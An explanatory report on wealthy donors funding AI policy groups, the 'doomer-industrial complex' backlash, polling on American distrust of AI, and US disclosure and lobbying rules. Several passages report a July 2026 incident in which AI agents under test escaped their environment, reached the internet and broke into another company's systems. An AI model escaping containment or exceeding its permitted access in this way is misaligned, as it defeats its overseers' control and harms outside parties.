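# Philanthropic funding of AI policy groups and the backlash against it

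## Who funds AI policy work, and what the dispute is about

AI policy is the laws, rules and government decisions on how companies may build, sell and use artificial intelligence. In the United States, non-profit groups do much of the research and advocacy on AI policy, and a small number of wealthy donors fund many of those groups. The largest of these donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former journalist. They give mostly on the advice of Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The AI groups it supports are mostly "safety-aligned", meaning they are mainly concerned with severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Critics say this funding has manufactured fear of AI and led to undue influence over policy. Defenders say it pays for work that markets and governments neglect, and that the AI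 industry also funds its own side of the debate.

### What the groups do, and why they need donors

One organisation often does several kinds of work. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) described several groups that had opened within a few months of each other. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had begun to publish research on the most advanced models. The similarly named Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute published opinion polls, had already met two dozen lawmakers, and planned to start lobbying, meaning asking legislators to back or oppose particular measures. The Center for AI Safety had just registered its first federal lobbyist.

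Other groups supply people, such as the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains fellows with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year policy placements (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023). By autumn 2023, fellows funded by Open Philanthropy worked for several of the senators who led on AI legislation, according to a Politico investigation described in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). Election campaigning is done separately, mainly through super PACs, which are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they act independently of the candidates.

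Almost none of this work can pay for itself. A think tank that shows a Senate office how to draft a reporting rule gives the advice away, and if the rule is good, everyone benefits. Coefficient Giving (2025) makes this point about many types of advocacy, whose benefits it calls diffuse and "hard to monetize". Companies can fund trade associations through dues because each member stands to gain a good deal. Fewer AI accidents would benefit the public at large, but no individual has much reason to pay for the work.

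Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, made a stronger claim in an interview, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Asked whether groups like Redwood Research, a technical safety organisation, would exist without philanthropy, he said they clearly would not. Berger has an interest in that answer, but a $36 million grant to Redwood in November 2025 makes it easy to believe. The argument explains why such groups need donors, but it doesn't show that their advice is good, since a group with bad advice would have the same trouble selling it.

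### The funders

Moskovitz and Tuna have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the largest share went to global health, with malaria prevention among the main causes. They fund both technical AI research and AI policy work, and were early backers of OpenAI, through a grant to its non-profit, and Anthropic, through an investment.

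Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, helped start the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. He gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* he put that year's grants at $51 million. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is relevant here mainly because he gave the institute one very large gift of cryptocurrency in 2021.

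Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was briefly a donor on a similar scale. FTX's Future Fund made grants in 2022 until the exchange collapsed that November. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation hostile to the movement, traces $17.9 million from the fund to a single philanthropic adviser, Longview Philanthropy. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

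Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, approaches AI policy as a matter of national security and competition with China. He chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and in 2021 founded a think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to continue its work.

Ten older or more conventional foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and the Omidyar Network, have pooled money in a fund called Humanity AI. Its first grants went to groups such as the AI Now Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology for work on labour, civil rights, journalism and education. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists these grants and does not mention human extinction.

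AI companies, their executives and their investors also fund AI policy work. Leading the Future is a super PAC network that wants light federal regulation. Its biggest named gifts in 2025 came from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Its rival, Public First, wants stricter rules and gets part of its money from Anthropic.

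That last fact spoils any picture of philanthropy on one side and industry on the other. The overlap is likely to grow: Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports. (Transformer, a news outlet on AI, discloses in the same article that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder.)

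### Effective altruism and catastrophic risk

Several of these donors have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. An AFP explainer in The Standard traces it to a 1972 argument by the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer argued that if we should ruin our clothes to save a drowning child, as most people agree, we should also give up comforts to save a child abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which estimates how much good particular charities do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate at least a tenth of their income.

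The effective altruism movement first worked on global poverty, then took up the suffering of farmed animals and later the risk of global catastrophe. Some members believe in longtermism, the view that protecting humanity's long-run future is a top moral priority because so many people may live in it. A related community, the rationalists around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, had warned since the 2000s that a machine much more intelligent than people might wipe out humanity.

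Catastrophic AI risk covers two different fears. One is that people might use AI to do enormous damage, for instance by designing a pathogen or attacking computer networks. The other is that an AI system might pursue aims its makers did not intend, and they might be unable to stop it. The second fear sounded outlandish when Open Philanthropy began to fund work on it. Berger told Smith that the probability seemed low at the time, but the consequences would be so large that the risk deserved attention anyway.

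The arithmetic behind this is an expected loss, the probability *p* of a disaster multiplied by the number *N* of lives it would take. With an invented *p* of one in a thousand and the eight billion people now alive, *p* × *N* is eight million deaths, more than ten times the number malaria kills in a year. Counting future generations, as longtermists do, makes the figure far larger. The case for a think tank grant depends on *p* and on how far the grant could lower it, but nobody can measure either the way they count malaria deaths. Coefficient Giving acknowledges this difficulty for catastrophic risks in general. When goals are this hard to measure, its staff rely on qualitative comparison and ranking instead of formal cost-effectiveness estimates. The movement's reputation for calculation therefore fits its malaria grants much better than its AI policy grants.

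The fear became less abstract in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents under test had escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broken into another company's systems. Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, places this incident at the start of the current dispute. It is evidence that developers can lose control of a system, but how much it should raise estimates of the risk of extinction is a separate question.

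EA is distinct from AI safety, and not all the funders are part of EA. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development has for many years received much more of the movement's money than AI. The movement has no leader or spokesperson. Tuna prefers to emphasize EA's ideas over the label, and Schmidt and the Humanity AI foundations did not come to AI through EA.

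### From donor to grantee

Good Ventures holds much of the couple's money but has no staff of its own. The staff are at Coefficient Giving, which began as a joint project of Good Ventures and GiveWell and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). It is more independent of GiveWell than of the couple, since Tuna chairs both of its governing boards and Moskovitz is a member of each (Coefficient Giving, *Our Structure*). Other donors now use it as well, and they supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025 (Berger 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*).

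According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a typical grant starts when a staff investigator finds a promising organisation and sounds out senior colleagues. The investigator spends one to three months examining its plans, budget and likely impact, then writes up the case for the grant. If senior staff give "conditional approval", Coefficient Giving sends a formal recommendation to the body that will pay, which may be Good Ventures, a related charity, or an outside charity that manages accounts for donors. That body makes its own legal checks and may in principle refuse, but over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have gone through, and most of the others were cancelled or postponed at the grantee's request. Coefficient Giving therefore effectively makes the decision at conditional approval, whichever body pays. Most grantees don't have to write a formal report afterwards,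 though the investigator usually checks in about every six months, and a grantee that wants more money goes through another investigation.

Tallinn's method, described in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, is more unusual. In the 2025 round, twelve evaluators each drew curves estimating how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn drew similar curves for how far to defer to each evaluator. Software combined the two sets of curves, and Tallinn could adjust the result. The round led to $34.33 million in recommended grants, including policy grants of $1.6 million for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute and $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank.

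Grant money may also pass through an intermediary, so someone who looked only at the last payment would miss the original donor. Matsakis found that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got its funding from Rethink Priorities, a think tank with links to EA that had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI governance.

### Chronology

- **2015:** Open Philanthropy starts to fund work on AI safety, seven years before ChatGPT.
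- **2017:** Open Philanthropy separates from GiveWell; Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gives $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit.
- **2021:** Buterin makes the cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute.
- **2022:** The FTX Future Fund hands out grants for most of the year; FTX collapses in November.
- **October 2023:** Politico reports that Open Philanthropy pays for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.
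- **August 2025:** Leading the Future launches.
- **November 2025:** David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, attacks a "Doomer Industrial Complex"; on the 18th Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI discloses the escape of its AI agents.
- **September 2026:** Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quits Anthropic with a public warning, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a slowdown; a White House memo then attacks EA as "globalist", as Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, relates from Axios.
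- **November 2026:** In the midterm elections 10 of Public First's 17 congressional candidates win, and at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48, many of them in safe seats, by the tally in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

### What people disagree about

In 2023, the critics in Politico's coverage feared that talk of long-term risk would distract Congress from more immediate rules that would restrict tech firms. Sacks and the White House now make the opposite complaint, that the same donors want regulation that would make American companies lose to China. Both groups of critics and the defenders disagree on three questions.

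One dispute is over how much money there is. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports the critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt's estimate that more than $1 billion has come from a small circle of donors: Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. That sum covers efforts to study existential risk as well as efforts to reduce it. Anyone calculating a total for political influence has to decide whether to include a laboratory's technical research, and that decision can change the total substantially.

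People also disagree about what the money changes. Sacks pointed to polls in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans think AI's benefits outweigh its harms, and blamed "propaganda money" for the gap. The two countries' media and politics are so different that the comparison cannot establish that the money caused it. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes on EA, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers that the billionaires talk about. This counts against Sacks's explanation. Effects on officials and on the groups themselves are harder to rule out. A group that agrees with its funder may have changed its mind for the money, or the funder may have picked it because it already agreed, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

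Even if the other two questions were fully answered, it would remain disputed whether giving this money is legitimate at all. Tuna told Stanford PACS that governments must justify themselves to voters and businesses to shareholders, while philanthropy has more freedom to take risks. Berger went further, telling Smith that "non-majoritarian" causes, those with a strong ethical case but no majority behind them, are exactly what philanthropy is for. This is easy to accept for malaria nets but harder for laws that bind everyone, where critics object precisely to the donors' freedom from voters. Defenders usually answer that elected legislators still decide, and that they would otherwise hear mostly from companies. By Lazzaro's figures, five large technology firms spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. That is a fair reply to critics who object only to the safety-aligned donors,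 but it doesn't address the objection that neither Moskovitz nor Andreessen should have so much say.

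## The "doomer-industrial complex" charge and the network maps behind it

Much of the case against the safety-aligned donors goes back to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies how the media cover technology and writes the newsletter AI Panic. By December 2023 she had added up grants made since 2014 and concluded that effective altruist funders had put half a billion dollars into an "AI existential risk" ecosystem. Her summary in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* cites the funders' websites and two public collections of grant data. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy. She left out grants for nearer-term problems such as lost jobs, privacy and disinformation.

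Weiss-Blatt's argument is strongest where she shows what Open Philanthropy's money paid for. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety organised an open letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She put Open Philanthropy's share of the centre's funds at over 90%. A year later, in Techdirt's *2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone*, she added that Open Philanthropy had given $7.5 million to Kurzgesagt and $4.3 million to Rational Animations, two YouTube channels that make animated explainers. Rational Animations acknowledged telling the funder that a video would work better if viewers could easily fall into an "intellectual rabbit hole" afterwards. The Center for AI Safety had meanwhile proposed banning open-source models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations, a limit that Meta's Llama 2 already exceeded.

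### How a group gets onto the map

In a post on X, preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt explained that her two earlier totals for the ecosystem, $500 million and $883 million, had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Including it brought her total to over $1 billion. By the end of 2024 her figure was $1.6 billion, about two-fifths of it from the cryptocurrency gift to the institute.

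Her count of hundreds of organisations has a different source from her dollar figures. The safety community publishes a directory of itself as a map, and a reader's comment on the launch post, *Map of AI Safety v2*, points out that AI Panic had just used it. *AISafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem* explains that the first version was filled from a spreadsheet and took suggestions through comments, a form and a chat server. The second version has 16 categories, including blogs, podcasts, newsletters and even "capabilities research", which is work that makes AI more powerful. A "graveyard" lists projects that have closed.

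Inclusion in this directory doesn't depend on receiving a grant. The map groups entries by the kind of work they do, so two neighbours may never have had any contact. Weiss-Blatt's links between donors and groups come from grant records, so each one represents a particular sum paid by a particular donor. She combines the directory with the grant records when she writes that with $1.6 billion the ecosystem "has grown to hundreds of organizations", and readers will naturally assume that the money went to all of them.

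Weiss-Blatt's own list of *Publications* includes a 2024 report, *The AI Technopanic and its Effects*, that she co-wrote for the Abundance Institute, a pro-innovation group in Utah. This tie doesn't make her grant figures wrong, but it shows that a map of associations can easily include its own author.

### From a newsletter to the White House

David Sacks gave the argument its name in November 2025, when he cited Weiss-Blatt's research in an attack on the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Roytburg that AI had enormous potential, that leaders across the political spectrum shared the funder's view of the risks, and that the funder supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. The spokesperson thus answered the suggestion that Open Philanthropy is hostile to technology, but did not address the grants, which it had already published.

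Sacks also had an interest in the matter. Hindustan Times reported in *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* that ethics officials had required his venture firm to sell some but not all of its AI holdings, and that some colleagues in the administration had privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation. He left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March 2026 to co-chair a White House technology council. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he had started his own AI super PAC by April.

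Partisan outlets extended the charge. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* traced the funding of journalism fellowships to Moskovitz, "a left-wing tech billionaire". Pirate Wires (2026) expected the AI companies' stock market listings to release well over $100 billion for philanthropy, much of it from employees who fear what they have built. These articles are good evidence of what critics allege but much weaker evidence that the allegations are true.

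In mid-September 2026, after several heads of AI companies had called for slower development, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Trump called the idea of an AI takeover "a hoax" (Scribner 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). In *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) described the post as part of a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared AI safety to Marxism-Leninism (Yáñez-Richards).

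The following week a memo began to circulate in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that its author was a political adviser to Trump who works outside the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". A section headed "The Anthropic knot" listed the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, its president, whose husband once led a philanthropy concerned with AI safety.

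The ties are real, though Daniela Amodei has said that she does not identify with the term. But Weiss-Blatt's argument was about who pays for what, and the passages Axios published contain little of it. They instead discuss abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, none of which the author directly connected to Amodei. Even if the claims about shrimp are all true, they don't show whether a grant changed an AI law.

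### What grants and acquaintances can prove

The phrase "doomer-industrial complex" combines four claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence: that the groups share funders, that they act together, that they don't believe their own warnings, and that their money created the public's distrust of AI.

Grant records are good evidence of common funding, and they largely confirm it. Safety-minded scholars describe much the same thing in friendlier terms. Campos and Schiff, for example, call it a "philanthropic ecosystem" in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. People disagree about how large the total is and which groups to include, but hardly anyone denies that a few donors support much of the field.

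Coordination is harder to establish. The Stanford Review tried to do so in an article about the summer of 2026. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. The Review connects both to EA. One of Guidelight's leaders, for example, has had an account on the movement's online forum since 2015 and spoke at one of its conferences in 2016. The Review draws similar connections for METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the escape of OpenAI's agents, and includes details of who had lived with, dated or married whom.

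Such a tie to EA is probably weak evidence that the organisers followed a common plan. It supports that hypothesis only to the extent that a link is more likely to be found if there was a plan than if there wasn't. AI safety was a tiny field until recently, and most people who have worked in it for ten years probably have a forum account, a former employer or a funder in common. A link would then be almost certain to turn up with or without a plan, so finding one barely changes the odds. For stronger evidence, the Review would have needed a comparison group, such as safety researchers who had refused to sign the letter.

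The article has better evidence about Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his departure on X, from an account less than a week old with no followers. Encode's general counsel was one of three people who reposted the announcement within 15 minutes. It is reasonable to conclude that Coxon and some allies had prepared the publicity, as people who leave a company with a public warning often do. But the article cites no instruction from a funder, and no advocacy group arranged the agents' escape, the failure at OpenAI that started these events.

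The Review also makes the network look more centralised than it is. It describes Tallinn as the founder and current leader of the Future of Life Institute, whereas Weiss-Blatt lists him as one of five co-founders.

The Review does not cite any grant paid to make several groups say the same thing, which would be stronger evidence of coordination than any number of friendships. Matthew Adelstein, the student who writes on EA, told Roytburg that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister". Participants at an EA conference in October 2026 also told AFP that the movement was not monolithic, in the report carried by Khaleej Times. They would say this whether or not it was true, but the Review has not shown that it is false.

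Near the end of its article, the Review raises the possibility that AI safety is "merely an instrument" for hiding other motives. Network maps can't settle the question of insincerity, because a grant looks the same whether or not the people involved believe in the cause. Private messages that contradicted public statements would be evidence, but the Review offers none.

People's actions mostly suggest otherwise. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, and puts the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20% (Fortune (2026)). Open Philanthropy began funding this work in 2015, when there was little to gain from it. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, and critics say the regulation they favour would help the company. That is a good reason to look closely at what they fund, but people can profit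 from something they sincerely believe, and the same is true of Sacks.

Adelstein added that when some wealthy people agree that a risk is serious, that "isn't an argument against it". He is right, but this doesn't answer Weiss-Blatt's complaint about who gets heard in Washington, which would stand even if every warning were true.

### Did the money make Americans distrust AI?

Sacks compares Chinese and American opinion using Ipsos polling figures reported in Stanford's annual AI Index. In the poll, 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans said that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. The question did not mention extinction or the kind of future system that worries Moskovitz and Tallinn, so the low American figure may have nothing to do with the fears raised by the groups they fund.

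The other countries in the poll are a better test than China. Aragon Research's *Public Opinion on AI in 2025* gives 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands, with the American figure between them, and 80% for Indonesia and 77% for Thailand. If grants to groups in Washington explained the American result, Canadians and the Dutch should be noticeably more positive about AI than Americans. The comparison is imperfect, because some of the donors' money reaches groups outside the United States and American news reaches other countries. But the pattern looks regional. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of Ipsos's surveys, Asians and Latin Americans tend to be more enthusiastic about AI, and Europeans and North Americans more nervous. A poll of 25 countries by the Pew Research Center (2025) also found more people concerned than excited about AI.

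The timing doesn't fit well either. Weiss-Blatt describes 2023 and 2024 as the years when AI panic flooded the media. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* shows that between 2022 and 2024 the share of people who saw more benefit than harm in AI rose in 18 of 26 countries, and from 52% to 55% overall. The overall share reached 59% in 2025, but the share then fell in 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos (2026) polled in both years. A change in so many countries at once more likely comes from something they have in common, such as AI products or the news about them.

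Americans have many other reasons for distrust. According to a summary of the 2026 AI Index on daily.dev, only 23% of the public expect AI to have a good effect on jobs, compared with 73% of experts, and only 31% trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* lists lost jobs, cyberattacks and mass surveillance as concerns that rank relatively high with the public.

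People who want more public pressure over AI have complained that talk of extinction does not produce it. *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper by the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, concludes that messages about existential risk "have not produced sustained mobilization", while concern rises when messages address more immediate harms, such as job loss. Weiss-Blatt seems to agree. Reletter's directory page for *AI PANIC* lists one of her 2026 headlines, "The Public Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings". This view is hard to reconcile with Sacks's view that those warnings turned the country against AI. If safety groups take the paper's advice and campaign about jobs, though, pollsters will find it harder to separate the effect of funded messages from ordinary worries.

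Fear of extinction from AI has become common. By September 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, according to a Politico poll cited in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Ten months earlier, Adelstein had remarked that people worry about other things, which now describes only part of public opinion.

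Funded messages may have contributed. In a University of Zurich study, texts about existential threats made readers more afraid of them. But similar warnings had circulated for years with much less effect. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, his nearly identical post drew 6.1 million views, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Views measure attention, not belief, and Coxon's post had a prepared launch. Still, between the two posts, AI agents had broken into another company, and the heads of several AI companies were soon asking for a slowdown. Such events explain a sudden rise better than grants that funders had been making since 2015. Forlini adds that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began attacking effective altruism.

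### The complaint that extinction crowds out present harms

Some of the harshest critics of this funding want more regulation. In 2023 Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* accused Open Philanthropy of "laundering" money through the Horizon Institute to obtain policies that suited Silicon Valley. In this view, legislators focused on a hypothetical superintelligence have less time for the systems that already decide who gets a loan or a job. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Deborah Raji, a researcher who audits AI systems, and her colleagues had already argued that policy debates assume AI works, although many systems in use do not.

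AlgorithmWatch (2025), a European group that campaigns on automated decisions, makes the argument more carefully. It takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making them the sole focus, and it mainly criticizes the methods of reasoning behind that focus. It argues that calculations about humanity's survival rest on guesses, even though they look rigorous, and that very large hypothetical numbers draw attention away from immediate damage that is harder to count. It also argues that extinction seems a politically neutral subject because everyone agrees it would be bad, so choosing it lets officials avoid disputes about who gains and who loses from AI today. The point about guesses is strong, since Coefficient Giving does not claim that it can measure such risks precisely.

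Kayser-Bril (2026), writing for the same group, goes further in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. Tobacco companies answered the evidence against cigarettes by calling for more research. AI companies, he argues, distract regulators with future dangers instead. This is almost the reverse of Sacks's theory, in which the same fears threaten the industry with regulation that would cripple it. Different companies may want different things, but because these fears can be used both to protect the industry and to attack it, they are poor evidence of anyone's motive.

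The Zurich study tested one part of the crowding-out argument on more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, according to SciTechDaily's *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025). Those who read apocalyptic warnings remained just as alert to present problems, and bias and job losses still worried them much more than extinction did. Ordinary readers can evidently keep both in mind, but a Senate office with two people working on technology or a foundation with a fixed budget may not be able to. AlgorithmWatch and Raji were mainly concerned about the attention of these institutions.

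## What US law allows and what it makes public

Weiss-Blatt could trace so many grants partly because much of the money Moskovitz and Tuna give comes from a private foundation, and US law makes foundations publish whom they pay. A donor using a different legal vehicle could fund similar work and leave hardly any public record. Two federal agencies run the system. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collects taxes and decides which non-profits are exempt, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) keeps the records of money in federal elections.

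### Foundations, charities and donor accounts

Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code covers charities. Donors may deduct gifts to them from their taxable income, and in exchange the charities may not campaign for or against candidates.

A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company and spends it mostly on grants. Its annual return, Form 990-PF, lists the grants it paid. Most non-profits can keep their donors' names out of the public copy of their returns, but foundations cannot, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. Anyone can therefore look up a foundation's donors and grant recipients. A foundation owes a 20% tax on any money it spends on lobbying.

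A public charity raises money from many donors or from several foundations. Most AI think tanks take this form. They may lobby within limits, and they file a similar return, Form 990, with a list of large donors called Schedule B. The IRS sees the donors' names, but the public version shows only the amounts. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), a charity with broad public support lists only donors who gave at least $5,000 and more than 2% of the year's contributions, so one that raised $20 million could leave out the name of someone who gave $390,000, even on the IRS's copy. People who want to know who funds a think tank usually have to search the foundations' returns for grants to it.

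A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, often one that an investment company set up for the purpose. The donor pays in cash or shares, takes the tax deduction at once and later recommends where the money should go. The charity legally owns the money and can refuse a recommendation, but rarely does. It lists the grants on its Form 990 as its own, without naming the donor who recommended them. Donors who want privacy like this arrangement, but many choose it simply because an account is much cheaper to run than a foundation.

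### How much a charity may lobby

By default, a charity may lobby as long as lobbying is not a "substantial part" of what it does, a test that Political Law Briefing (2026) calls vague. Section 501(h) of the tax code offers an alternative, a limit that depends on how much the charity spends on its charitable purposes in a year. For a charity that spends $5 million, the sum looks like this:

| Part of the charity's spending | Share it may use for lobbying | Amount |
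|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $3.5 million | 5% | $175,000 |
| All $5 million | 8% | $400,000 |

MultiState, a lobbying firm, explains that a charity may spend at most a quarter of its allowance, here $100,000, on asking the public to press legislators. The allowance is capped at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and one that lobbies too much over four years may lose its tax exemption.

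These limits restrict think tanks less than one might expect, because tax law defines lobbying narrowly, as trying to influence legislation. Pressing a federal agency for a new AI rule doesn't count. Treasury rules also exempt "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), such work "may advocate a particular position or viewpoint" if it sets out the facts fully enough for readers to reach their own conclusion. A think tank could write a long and fair-minded case for licensing AI developers and send it to every senator without the spending counting toward its $400,000 limit.

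### Why a foundation can fund a group that lobbies

A foundation may not earmark a grant for lobbying, which means agreeing with the grantee, in writing or orally, that the money will be used to lobby. But it may support charities that lobby. The foundation owes no tax on a general support grant, which the charity can spend as it likes, even if the charity later uses the money to lobby. The charity's own limit on lobbying still applies. The IRS (2004) confirmed in a letter that foundations may give this kind of support.

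A foundation funding a specific project may safely give up to the amount of the project's budget that isn't for lobbying. In an example from the regulation, a charity plans a $200,000 project and expects to spend $20,000 of that on lobbying. A foundation may safely give up to $180,000. If it gives the full $200,000, it owes tax on $20,000.

The foundation may rely on the charity's budget unless it has reason to doubt the figures. In another of the regulation's examples, a charity budgets $50,000 a year for lobbying but spends $90,000 of its $100,000 on lobbying. The foundation learns this and pays a second instalment of $40,000 anyway, and the charity does the same again. All but $10,000 of that instalment is taxed.

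The test counts each foundation's grants separately. Two foundations could give $150,000 and $50,000 to the $200,000 project, covering its full budget, lobbying included, and owe no tax. A stricter rule would close this apparent loophole but make foundations liable for decisions that belong to the charity. The records don't show whether a grant marked "general support" paid for lobbying or for office rent. The charity's return gives a total for lobbying, but readers can't match that total to a particular funder.

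### Advocacy groups, super PACs and companies

Groups that want to do more political work often register under section 501(c)(4). Individuals and companies may give them any amount but can't deduct it as a charitable gift. These groups may lobby without limit and support candidates as long as this isn't their primary activity. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* explains that people usually take this to mean a group must spend less than half of its money on supporting candidates.

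A 501(c)(4) files a Form 990, but since 2020 it has not had to name its donors, even to the IRS. Steptoe's *Treasury and IRS Finalize Donor Disclosure Rollback* traces the change to a decision the IRS made in July 2018. A federal court in Montana struck down that decision a year later because the IRS had not first asked for public comment. The IRS then did so and adopted much the same rule. The group must still keep the names in case the IRS asks for them.

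The tax return shows more about a group's spending than about its donors. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* used tax filings to examine American Resolve, the 501(c)(4) behind a campaign for "market-friendly" technology policy. In 2022 the group received $505,000 from donors it did not name. It spent $266,405, of which $200,405 went to Targeted Victory, a Republican consultancy whose vice president had set up American Resolve.

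Foundations may give to a 501(c)(4) too, but on stricter terms than to a charity. They must vet the group and monitor its spending, a duty called "expenditure responsibility", according to Adler & Colvin's *Proactive Grantmaking Can Reach Beyond the Public Charity Grantee* (2017). They must also forbid the group to lobby with the grant, according to the Alliance for Justice's *How can foundations support policy change*. Donors who want to fund a 501(c)(4)'s lobbying therefore usually give personally.

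Super PACs may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies, unions and other political committees. The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists who may not give, including foreign nationals and federal contractors. A super PAC reports every donor who gives more than $200 in a year, and the FEC publishes the reports. When a non-profit gives, however, the report names the non-profit but not its donors. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* cautions that the original source of a super PAC's money may therefore stay hidden.

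A limited liability company (LLC) gives a donor the most freedom. The owners put in their own money, get no tax deduction for it, and can make grants, invest, lobby or buy advertisements without filing a public return. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan chose this form for their philanthropy in 2015.

Election contributions are an exception to this privacy. Under the FEC's *Partnership and LLC contributions*, a contribution from an LLC owned by one person counts as the owner's unless the LLC has chosen to be taxed as a corporation. An LLC taxed as a corporation may give to a super PAC in its own name, so the public may see only an unfamiliar company name. The Elias Law Group warns its clients that such an LLC can still break the law by passing on someone else's money.

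### What lobbying reports leave out

Organisations that employ lobbyists file quarterly reports with Congress. These list the lobbyists, the approximate amount spent, the issues and bills, and the chambers or agencies the lobbyists contacted. They do not name the officials contacted or show which side of a bill the lobbyists took. They rarely name funders, because an organisation has to list an outside backer only if it helps plan or direct the lobbying.

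A think tank's quarterly lobbying figure is a poor guide to how much the group does to shape a law, because lobbying reports leave out much of that work. An employee who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying doesn't have to register as a lobbyist. The reports also don't have to include advertisements that ask the public to call Congress, or the salary of a fellow in a Senate office.

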